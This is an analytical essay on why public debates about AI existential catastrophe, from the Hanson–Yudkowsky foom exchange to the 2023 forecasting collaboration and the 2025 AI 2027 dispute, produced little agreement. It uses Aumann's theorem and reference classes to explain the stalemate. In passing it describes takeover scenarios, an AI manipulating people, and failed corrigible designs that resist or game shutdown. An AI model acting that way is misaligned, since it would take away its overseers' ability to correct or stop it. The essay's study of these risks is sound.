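# Why recorded debates about AI catastrophe produced so little agreement between the participants

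## The recorded debates and what convergence would have looked like

Since 2008, economists, computer scientists and forecasters have argued on the record over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. They have argued in blog posts, chat rooms, podcasts and a concert hall, and in two studies that researchers designed partly to test whether opponents could persuade each other. Few of them noticeably changed their estimates of the risk.

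Such an estimate is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. The concerned side of the dispute puts the risk high, and the sceptical side puts it low. Three ideas come up in nearly every exchange between them.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost every kind of mental work. Some sceptics think the notion is incoherent because intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project expects such systems soon, and its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that although nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, Mozart was plainly smarter than a tree shrew, and "superintelligence" is meant for gaps of that size.

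In November 2025, two opposed teams of authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations, and that nobody had solved it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, so that each gain speeds the next. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints an early description of it by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In his example, an imaginary firm called UberTool builds tools that help it build better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and enters other markets only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

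The concerned argument is that AI research will at some point produce systems more capable than people, perhaps very fast once AI does the research. In this view, if nobody has learned to align these systems by then, they will pursue ends that people did not choose, and people will be unable to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, stressed that there would be no second attempt. In *Ngo and Yudkowsky*, his 2021 chat log with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he wrote that humanity must succeed "on the very first try in the dangerous regimes where one mistake kills you".

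Sceptics reject different steps in the argument for catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected many inventors to improve AI over decades or centuries, as happened with farming and industry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment.

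### The main records

- In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else ("foom"). Their book holds fifty-five chapters of posts, three of them by the guests Carl Shulman and James Miller. The two men met again in June 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, an event that Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also describe. The transcript runs to about sixty pages.
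- From September to November 2021 Yudkowsky debated other researchers in text chat, among them Ngo, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Rohin Shah. MIRI (2021) lists twelve logs, which it published almost unedited. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated the first, which spans a week.
- In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, AI among them. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the numbers: 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's forecasts, as they explain in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.
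- In April and May 2023 the institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents look for something that would test their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven concerned and eleven sceptical participants for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.
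- On 22 June 2023 four scientists debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, before a full house in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The organisers scheduled an hour and a half in Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).
- In April 2025 two widely read texts appeared: "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI with electricity. Narayanan had already talked with Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of "AI 2027", on the podcast Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024). Kapoor was to debate Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland online on 6 May 2025, as MacKenzie, in *AI as Transformative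 or Normal Technology*, announced. Kokotajlo and Narayanan met again on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*. Essays in reply and the joint statement followed.

The debates addressed different questions. Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed how fast and how locally AI would improve. The participants in the 2021 logs mostly took the danger as given. Ngo conceded in his second message that aligning arbitrarily capable AI seemed very difficult, and he and Yudkowsky then disputed whether humanity would have to face the problem in that full form. The Toronto speakers disagreed about whether there was a threat at all, and the 2025 teams disagreed mainly about pace. So some of the "sceptical" participants were sceptical only relative to their opponents, and a failure to agree between two worried researchers differs from one between Bengio and LeCun, who disagreed about whether the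 threat existed.

### Four outcomes

People judging whether a debate "worked" often fail to distinguish four outcomes. The participants' credences may move closer together, which is the only outcome of the four that is convergence. Each side may learn to state the other's case in terms the other would accept. The participants may find the point on which they differ, ideally a crux, which is a question whose answer would change a participant's view of the main question. Or the audience may change its views while the speakers keep theirs.

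Any of these can happen without the rest. The groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together could summarise each other's arguments well but barely converged. Sixteen minutes into the log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion, Ngo said that one crux for him was whether speeding up alignment research would take a dangerously powerful AI. Half an hour later he wrote that he understood Yudkowsky's position better, but neither man offered a new estimate of the risk in that first hour. Even people who argue in good faith may not share a crux. The AI Futures Project called recursive self-improvement its key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who replied in AI as Normal Technology that it was not a crux for them. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the Toronto audience changed their opinions, but that figure does not show whether the four speakers changed theirs.

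Scholars in other fields report similar mixtures. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on answers from researchers who had worked with an opponent on a joint study. About 34 percent said that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs to some degree, 24 percent described no updating, and 41 percent gave answers that the analysts classified as complicated. Some in the last group said that they now knew when their own theory held and when their rival's did. These are self-reports, and a shift by either party counted, so the 34 percent figure probably overstates how often participants changed their own minds. Still, the answers suggest that opponents in other fields also come to understand their disagreement better while largely keeping their views.

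Only the two forecasting studies systematically collected participants' credences. In the other debates, a reader has to infer changes of mind from what people said. In the 2023 collaboration, the median credences started at 25 percent for the concerned group and 0.1 percent for the sceptics, a ratio of 250 to 1. Substantial convergence would have brought the medians within a small multiple of each other, and participants would have attributed the change to something they heard from the other side rather than something they read in the news.

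### Why the lack of agreement is a puzzle

Aumann's four-page statistics paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives a reason to find the lack of agreement odd, even though disagreement is ordinary and the disputed event has no precedent. Aumann proved that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly keep holding different credences, however different their evidence.

The theorem is about two Bayesian reasoners. Each starts with a prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing the evidence, and uses the rules of probability to revise it into a posterior. A fact is common knowledge between them when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If the two have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

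Aumann illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose Ann and Bob both start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Someone who has then seen *h* heads in *n* tosses should assign a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to heads on the next toss. Each makes one private toss. Ann gets heads and moves to 2/3, while Bob gets tails and moves to 1/3. They tell each other these probabilities without describing their tosses. Ann can infer from 1/3 that Bob got tails, and Bob can infer from 2/3 that Ann got heads. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

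Now suppose each of them tosses the coin several times without telling the other how many. Ann sees three heads and one tail, and Bob sees one head and three tails. The formula again gives 2/3 and 1/3, but each estimate now has four times as much evidence behind it. Bob cannot tell whether Ann's estimate rests on one toss or many, and may give more weight to his own. They may still disagree after exchanging estimates once, but if they keep announcing revised estimates, they will continue revising until the two are equal.

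The proof uses only averaging. Ann may know more than what she and Bob commonly know, but if her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same number whatever her extra information is. Averaging over all the possibilities for that information therefore gives Ann's number as the probability of the event given the common knowledge alone. By the same reasoning, that probability is also Bob's number, so the two numbers are equal.

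Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as Aumann showed with a small example. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, the event occurs in states 1 and 4, and the true state is 1. Ann can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, so her credence is 1/2. Bob can tell only whether it is state 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but they still differ because Bob cannot rule out state 3, where Ann would not know his credence. They can reach agreement by announcing their credences. Bob announces 1/3, which publicly excludes state 4. Ann then announces that she is still at 1/2. This gives Bob new evidence, because in state 3 her credence would have dropped to zero. He excludes that state too and moves to 1/2.

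Persistent disagreement between people who respect each other is therefore a sign that something in the ideal has failed. The first two AI debaters knew this well. Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen had written in "Are Disagreements Honest?" that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible (quoted in Econlib, 2015). Yudkowsky titled two of his closing posts in 2008 "True Sources of Disagreement" and "The Mechanics of Disagreement". The same puzzle appeared in the 2022 tournament, where participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side materially moved the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) remark in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this "would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents".

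### Where the ideal can fail

Few people think that real debaters meet Aumann's conditions, and Aumann pointed out that people who admire each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic bias. His theorem is more useful for explaining why disagreement persists. If two people trade estimates for months and still disagree, at least one of its conditions did not hold, and each of the main explanations of the AI stalemate corresponds to the failure of a different condition.

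The participants may not have started with the same prior. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls identical priors an especially doubtful assumption, and Aumann accepted that swapping estimates makes no sense if the differences are "innate". According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics in their study relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. If a person's starting probability depends on which past cases seem comparable, two people can share all their evidence and still disagree widely.

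Another explanation is that some evidence is hard to communicate. Yudkowsky told Ngo that certain points "defeat my abilities as an explainer". This is not enough by itself, since Ann never had to explain her toss to Bob. A listener can learn from a speaker's credence without hearing the evidence behind it, provided the listener believes that the evidence exists and that the speaker has weighed it properly. So we also need to explain why the listener discounts the speaker's credence. One reason, as in the case of the unknown tosses, is that the listener cannot see how much experience it is based on.

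Different standards of proof create another obstacle to agreement. Aumann's reasoners exchange probabilities, but a speaker who says the other side has not proved its case is applying a rule about who must prove what, and listeners cannot infer from that how likely the speaker thinks catastrophe is. If the sceptic thinks the concerned speaker must prove danger, and the concerned speaker thinks the builders must prove safety, each can win by their own rule on the same evidence.

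The theorem also requires both people to have the same event in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, in which world population is below one million or yearly output is below a trillion dollars. A future in which billions of people lived comfortably under machines they could not overrule would fall outside that definition but inside the broader one that many writers concerned about AI use. Two people who agree on how likely each possible future is can therefore still give different probabilities of catastrophe.

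Finally, both people have to report their probabilities honestly. Aumann's condition holds if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, which is hard to expect of someone arguing an assigned side in front of a paying crowd, or of someone whose employer builds the technology. This explanation fits Toronto better than it fits the forecasting studies. Rosenberg and colleagues kept their participants anonymous in print, which removed the crowd and much of the public penalty for changing their minds, yet the two groups hardly changed their forecasts. If social pressure kept them from doing so, most of it must have come from something other than a live audience.

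## Disagreement over which past cases to compare AI with

In November 2008, near the start of his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that they agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. Their largest difference, he said, was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent (Hanson and Yudkowsky). Hanson traced the gap to the abstractions each relied on, meaning descriptions that keep a few features of a thing and ignore the rest.

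Anyone who wants a starting probability for a new event has to decide which past events resemble it. These events are called the reference class. Forecasters who rely on how those events turned out take the outside view, and those who model how the new case works take the inside view.

### Growth spurts or the arrival of brains

Hanson compared AI with past jumps in the rate of growth. In "Outside View of the Singularity", a post from June 2008, he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was fairly steady between jumps. According to Hanson's figures, which Yudkowsky set out in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the hunting population doubled every 230,000 years, the farming population doubled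 every 860 years, and the modern economy doubles about every 15 years.

Hanson inferred from this series that another jump would be substantially overdue within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to month. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that farmers multiplied about 250 times as fast as hunters had. Another jump of that size would cut a doubling time of 15 years to about three weeks, and the economy would grow roughly 100,000-fold in a year.

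So Hanson's outside view led him to expect very large changes, but he doubted that the gains would go to one machine. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much smaller leads. He attributed the smaller leads mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors, and he expected the leaking to continue.

Hanson's series of growth eras is short, and what doubles changes from brain size to population to economic output. Hanson admitted in IEEE Spectrum that the earliest eras were speculative. He defended his approach on the grounds that economists had a good record with the concepts he used. He argued that thousands of researchers had tested ideas about growth and innovation on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own concepts and few other analysts had adopted them. In "Test Near,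 Apply Far", Hanson imagined someone proposing a new kind of matter to fill the voids between distant galaxies. He argued that we should look for that matter nearby, where we can check, before trusting the theory.

Hanson's nearest historical match for a self-improving project was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that developing tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a few big insights cannot replace them.

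Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the comparable cases were the first molecule that copied itself and the arrival of human intelligence, because each brought a new way of searching for designs that work. Natural selection tries variants blindly, while a brain can reason about designs that nobody has tried. An AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to search as well as the designs it found. Both men used farming as an example, but Hanson cited it because growth sped up afterward, while Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, valued it because settled trade led to debt records and then to writing.

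He did not want to forecast from his own two cases either. In "The Weak Inside View" he wrote that engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they can predict each of its parts precisely. For familiar projects, where people are too optimistic and surprises are common, he considered the record of similar projects a better guide than any plan. He thought both methods fail when the causes are new, and that the best we can do then is think through those causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. His example was Moore's law, the long, steady growth in computing power. Human engineers produced that trend, so he argued that progress should speed up if minds running a million times faster took over their work, but he declined to say by how much.

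Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) defends such reasoning in a dialogue. Two observers who have never met an intelligence argue about the first humans. The Believer expects brains to design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic answers that natural selection needs millions of years to do that, and that hominids have so far made only handaxes. The Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the hominids' genome, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. We know that the Believer was right, though the Skeptic's objections sound sensible given the record up to that point.

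Yudkowsky granted in the comments that the parable was an analogy and proved nothing, since he had picked it using outside knowledge. One reader remarked that it made radical change look possible without making it probable. But the parable does expose a weakness in Hanson's rule about testing ideas on nearby cases. Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone foresee human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginable observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of it.

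Hanson's closing complaint in "What Core Argument?" was that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to double about sixty times in roughly a week, and that the usual historical comparisons suggested nothing like it. Yudkowsky wanted to include the origins of life and of human minds among the comparisons, Hanson wrote, "but why should we accept this reference?" Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years of work to reach a critical point and smaller gains after it, but this did not answer Hanson's question about the choice of cases.

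### The same evidence from two starting points

The choice of past cases can greatly change the estimate, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose Ann and Bob, the two reasoners from Aumann's coin example, want to estimate the probability that one AI project will come to dominate the world. Ann compares AI with major inventions. She lists 198, none of which gave its first owners that kind of dominance, and the coin formula, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives her 1/200, or 0.5 percent. Bob compares AI with new kinds of optimiser. He counts two, the first replicator and the human brain, both of which took over, and the same formula gives him 3/4, or 75 percent.

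They then see the same evidence, perhaps an AI that improves its own training. Both judge this evidence ten times as likely if one project is going to dominate as if none is. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten. Ann's odds go from 1:199 to 10:199, and Bob's from 3:1 to 30:1. The table gives the resulting probabilities, along with those for weaker and stronger evidence.

| Factor by which the evidence favours dominance | Ann | Bob |
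|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (evidence against) | 0.05% | 23% |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 97% |
| 200 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 98% | over 99.9% |

Bob's odds are 597 times Ann's in every row. Their percentages converge only when the evidence is strong enough to outweigh both starting points. For an event with no precedent, evidence that strong may not be available until the event is under way.

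Ann could also doubt her choice of class, since the inventions in it were all tools that people operated. If she allows a 10 percent chance that Bob's class is the right one, her starting probability rises to about 8 percent, sixteen times what it was. Bob has just as much reason to doubt his choice. He noticed his two optimisers because they took over, and any that failed early would have left little trace.

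Real debaters have a harder time agreeing than Ann and Bob, because they also disagree about what counts as evidence. Hanson debated the risk again years later, and his opponent concluded in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* that he could make Hanson worry only by convincing him to track a different metric. A reader suggested giving Hanson reasons to change his forecast of when automation would take most jobs. Someone who compares AI with past economic growth will give little weight to a striking new ability in a laboratory until it affects the economy.

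### Does choosing the class settle the answer?

Yudkowsky thought it did, and argued this at length in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He accepted the experiments behind the outside view. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said that was also when they usually finished.

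Yudkowsky argued that forecasting from past cases works for homework because the next essay resembles past essays as closely as they resemble one another, like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He thought farming, industry and self-improving AI do not resemble one another in that way, so the method's success with homework is little evidence that it will work for AI.

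Yudkowsky called the resulting argument "reference class tennis". A commenter known as taw had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his account had always failed. Hanson grouped it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, he would group it with the origin of life. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their class. Yudkowsky suspected that people often look for a class that supports what they already believe and then present the result as the neutral outside view.

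Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end discussion, since Hanson's 2008 post had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Hanson objected that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually did not try to cut discussion short. Hanson added that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the useful question was how well grounded each side's abstractions were.

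The case for keeping reference classes is that people are bad at judging when the old rules have stopped applying. Hanson's example was the dot-com boom, when investors had plenty of reasons to think the economy was different. Anyone who drops the historical record because AI is new is relying on the same kind of judgment as those investors. Hanson also thought that people like inside views because they can use them to show off what they know.

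Yudkowsky's safeguard was to make only weak, qualitative predictions, but he included among them that some AI would improve itself past everyone else, instead of the whole economy speeding up together. That prediction is hard to accept as weak, because it was the main point in dispute between him and Hanson. A forecaster can still use past cases as a partial check by trying several reference classes and reporting how much the answer changes. When it changes from 0.5 to 75 percent, as it does between Ann and Bob, history gives too little guidance to support confidence on either side.

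Different reference classes do not fully explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson, though. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his own series of growth modes broke down, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. He still put the sudden rise of a single AI below 1 percent. He must therefore have given it a probability of at most 2 to 4 percent even if the series broke down, so his low estimate did not rest only on the historical pattern.

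Hanson's choice of cases rested largely on his view of how innovations spread. Commenting on *Surprised by Brains*, he pointed out that chimpanzees could not copy the improvements in human brains because genes rarely cross between species. People, however, copy one another's inventions all the time, so he asked what would stop AI systems from doing the same. Yudkowsky answered that the important improvements would be rewrites of the AI's own mind, which a human could not simply install. That explains why humans might fall behind, but Hanson had also asked about rival AIs, and he told Yudkowsky that this was "the key point" on which he had been waiting for an argument. The two had found that their choice of cases depended partly on whether AIs could copy one another's improvements, a question that evidence could help answer.

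### What each debater made of deep learning

Deep learning, the training of large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, took off after the 2008 exchange, and both men had expected something else. Yudkowsky had written about AI that rewrites its own code. Hanson had guessed that emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, would arrive before hand-coded AI, and he had accepted most veteran AI researchers' view that direct coding was many decades from success.

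In the second of their 2021 chat logs, Yudkowsky told Ngo that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, and the deep learning revolution in general had shifted his views a lot. He said he had concentrated on recursive self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson's objections. He thought that argument was correct but about the wrong subject, because he had missed that the objections could fail earlier and in a more boring way, when researchers made progress on a problem by using ten thousand specialised chips.

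Ngo objected that Yudkowsky's old argument relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make recursive self-improvement less relevant, and that the argument was incorrect once this premise was included. Yudkowsky accepted the point. Ngo added that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the key to the danger. Yudkowsky replied that he had always meant self-improvement as the way AI would go much further once it was already capable, not as the way it would reach human-level generality.

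His posts from 2008 fit that description imperfectly. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", the nightmare scenario is a program that starts out duller than its makers and improves itself to the level of a very smart human. In another scenario, researchers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, possibly with huge amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky called this less likely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Deep learning has looked more like the second scenario than the first.

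Yudkowsky nevertheless judged that events had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been, because such simple systems had generalised so well and improved so quickly with more computing power. But he also concluded that AI might spend some time at useful levels short of superintelligence before any intelligence explosion, so part of his own model had failed too. A critic could fairly add that this kind of mistake is to be expected from reasoning about mechanisms without a track record.

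Hanson's views changed much less in his later statements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more later and the arguments he had heard did not persuade him. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he still based his forecast on past growth. He wrote that if the trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and the economy might then double every few months or faster. This was somewhat tamer than his 2008 forecast, which had the transition taking a few years at most and the economy then doubling every week to month, but both relied on the same comparison with past growth.

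*What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) excerpts a 2023 essay in which Hanson named three things he considered rare in the history of technology: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. The fast, local scenario requires all three. If each happened one time in ten, and independently, all three would happen together one time in a thousand. A reader of the excerpts replied that the first two go together, because an ability to improve oneself would make progress fast. If those two always occurred together, the figure would be one in a hundred. These probabilities are again only illustrative, but Hanson's conclusion depends on whether AI's features would combine as they have in other technologies.

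He also kept to his rule about abstractions. In *Vet Abstractions* he advised people outside universities to test new concepts against examples before trusting them. He called this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, one he had often made.

His view stayed steady partly because of the class of past cases he chose. The growth transitions are few and mostly thousands of years apart or more, so fifteen years of news about AI could add nothing to the list. Yudkowsky's two cases are just as fixed. If a debater's starting probability comes from a few ancient events, new evidence can change their estimate only through arguments about what AI is like, where the two sides agree least.

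Outsiders who tried to score the old debate met the same difficulty. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objected that the post gave Hanson predictions he would not have accepted. The commenter remembered Hanson's model as implying that deep learning could not work at all, because intelligence would need custom engineering for many separate skills. Hanson stated his model in terms of growth and innovation, so people can easily disagree about what it implied for a particular technique.

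### Electricity or a new kind of agent

By 2025 the debate had new participants and newer comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. Electric power took decades to transform factories because owners had to change their buildings, machines and working practices. If AI follows the same pattern, the speed of laboratory progress would matter less than how fast firms, hospitals and governments reorganise, and people would have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly rejected treating AI as something like a separate species.

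The AI Futures Project compares AI with workers and researchers, and in its scenario "AI 2027", developers gradually lose control of what these AIs are doing. The history of electricity lacks the most important feature of such an agent, since no electric motor ever redesigned a factory or built a better motor. A closer precedent would be the arrival of a more capable kind of being among less capable ones. The concerned forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited used a precedent of this kind when they started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

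The 2008 debate split in the same way, with one side starting from how innovations have spread and the other from the arrival of a new sort of mind. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more cautious about speed than Hanson, however, who expected an economy that could double in weeks. All three start from the history of technology, but their forecasts differ because Narayanan and Kapoor look at how long individual inventions took to spread, while Hanson looked at how growth rates have jumped.

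The newer comparisons have an advantage over the older ones because people can watch part of the disputed mechanism at work. The electricity comparison suggests a long delay because humans had to do the reorganising. If AI agents come to do much of it, by rewriting a company's software and procedures so that agents can use them more easily, the delay should shrink and electricity becomes a worse guide. If firms buy capable agents and still need years to change how they work, electricity remains a better guide. Neither result would show whether people can control such agents, so someone who reasons from the extinction of large mammals could accept a slow start and still be almost as worried about the outcome.

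## Intuitions the speakers could not put into words

In the 2021 chats, Yudkowsky gave another reason why his arguments about what AI is like persuaded so few people. He thought his most important judgments came from experience his opponents lacked, so he could tell them his conclusions but not what made him sure of them. Judgment that people gain through practice and cannot fully state as argument is called tacit knowledge. For example, a beginner can memorise everything a cyclist says about staying upright and still fall off.

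If the speakers relied on intuitions they could not put into words, an honest and patient debater could be right about AI and still fail to persuade a reasonable opponent. But someone who is merely overconfident can give the same explanation for failing to persuade their critics.

### Homework nobody could set

Expected utility gave the most trouble. An agent that follows it gives each outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, multiplies the number by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose rain has a 30 percent chance, getting wet counts as −10 and carrying an umbrella as −2. Leaving the umbrella at home scores −3 on average and taking it scores −2, so the agent takes it. Yudkowsky expected any AI that could solve many new and difficult problems to weigh possible futures roughly this way. Such an AI would tend to steer the world towards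 whatever it wanted, and people might be in the way.

In their second log, Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck on the concept of utility. Ngo asked what a human's utility function, the rule that assigns numbers to what someone values, is defined over. People might care about their own sensations, the state of the world, or how that state came about, and it is not obvious which of these should get the numbers. Yudkowsky replied that to have the concept as he had it, Ngo would need to "do homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". One set might be to take agents whose choices seemed to break the rules of expected utility and work out, a few dozen times over, how to drain money from them.

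Soares mentioned an example in a later log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, of someone who treats one apple as worth one orange and also as worth two. A trader can swap this person an apple for two oranges, then swap one orange back for the apple. The trader is left with the apple and an extra orange, and can repeat the trick until the oranges run out. It would not work on someone who gave each fruit a single value.

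Anyone can follow one such exercise, but Yudkowsky thought that doing dozens would teach people to see the pattern even where nobody was consciously weighing anything. Ngo suggested honour as a possible exception, since it can lead people to turn down money. Yudkowsky said that one could see honour as helping to steer towards an outcome. Ngo objected that people often do not experience their principles that way, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky answered that this was a defect in people's awareness of their own workings and did not show that they worked differently. He may have been right, but that answer makes it hard to say what would count against the theory.

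He then wrote that the typical person in effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many of his readers belonged, had no experience of discovering a hidden order and applying it correctly to new cases. They were instead familiar with slogans such as "capitalism is responsible for everything wrong with the world", which people can stretch to fit any event. When he extended his own idea to a case where it was not obvious, they assumed he was doing the same. He concluded that trying to convey "the real source of the knowledge feels doomed".

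In a later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to science as a whole. He believed that real science passes from mentor to student "in rare lineages and apprenticeships", and that China gets little from its heavy spending on universities and journals because it has few such lineages. He gave no figures to support this.

### Testing the argument

If Yudkowsky's high estimate of the risk rests on judgment he gained by practice, and nobody can pass on practice in a conversation, then it seems that no conversation could have given Ngo the same estimate.

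Some of the practice behind the first premise came from the long time Yudkowsky and Soares spent on corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. They told Shah that MIRI had hoped to reconcile corrigibility with expected utility and had failed. One kind of attempt produced an AI that would try to talk people into shutting it down whenever things were going badly for it, and another produced an AI that would bet at unreasonable odds that nobody would shut it down. A researcher who has watched many such designs fail has grounds to expect the next one to fail, but a listener who hears only that they failed cannot tell how many there were or how good they were, just as Bob could not tell how many tosses Ann's estimate was based on.

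But practice makes people reliable mainly when they find out about their mistakes, as a chess player does by losing. Nobody had practised on machines cleverer than people, and Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, natural selection and humans. His experience is therefore a better reason to trust him when he says a particular safety proposal has a flaw than when he says humanity will almost certainly fail.

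Yudkowsky also had knowledge that he could have put into words but chose not to. In September 2021 Ngo wrote up his own, more hopeful case and suggested that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from human evolution without a detailed account of what separates people from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky commented that he did have a more detailed picture. He thought the world would not benefit if he won debates by correctly listing what existing AI designs lacked, presumably because the list would help people build dangerous AI. He later told Ngo that publishing a true theory of AI capabilities would do harm, and that an argument based on a false one would be unsound. Listeners could not check the reasoning he withheld any more than they could check intuitions he was unable to express.

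These chats only weakly tested the second premise, that conversation cannot pass on practice, because nobody set or did the few dozen exercises. The speakers got further when they worked through a concrete case. Shah asked for a story of how things would go wrong, and Yudkowsky proposed a scaled-up version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained on video games, text, puzzles and robot tasks. He described how it might come to manipulate people through the same kind of planning it used against enemies in Super Mario Brothers. Shah doubted that this would happen so quickly but otherwise accepted most of the story. He found that he disagreed instead about why the system's goals would be bad in the first place. Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, wrote that this part felt like more tangible progress than the abstract discussion.

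Shah came to understand the MIRI position quite well. Soares asked him to describe, in terms MIRI would accept, which parts of the problem remained hard and why, and judged his answer "passable". Shah still found MIRI's confidence puzzling. He usually agreed that people would have to solve each difficulty to *guarantee* safety, but not that leaving it unsolved meant near-certain death. Perhaps he lacked a practised sense of how projects go wrong. The arguments may also have shown only that AI is dangerous, which he already believed.

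Yudkowsky had said that learning specifics often changes people's views in a direction they could have predicted beforehand. For example, he said, someone who knows in detail how bodies and computers use energy can see that the two amounts have almost nothing to do with each other. He expected that anyone who learned more about general intelligence would similarly stop using the brain to estimate how much computation an AI needs. He worried that people needed "some life experience with actual discoveries" to appreciate this. Ngo described an experience that fits poorly with Yudkowsky's idea.

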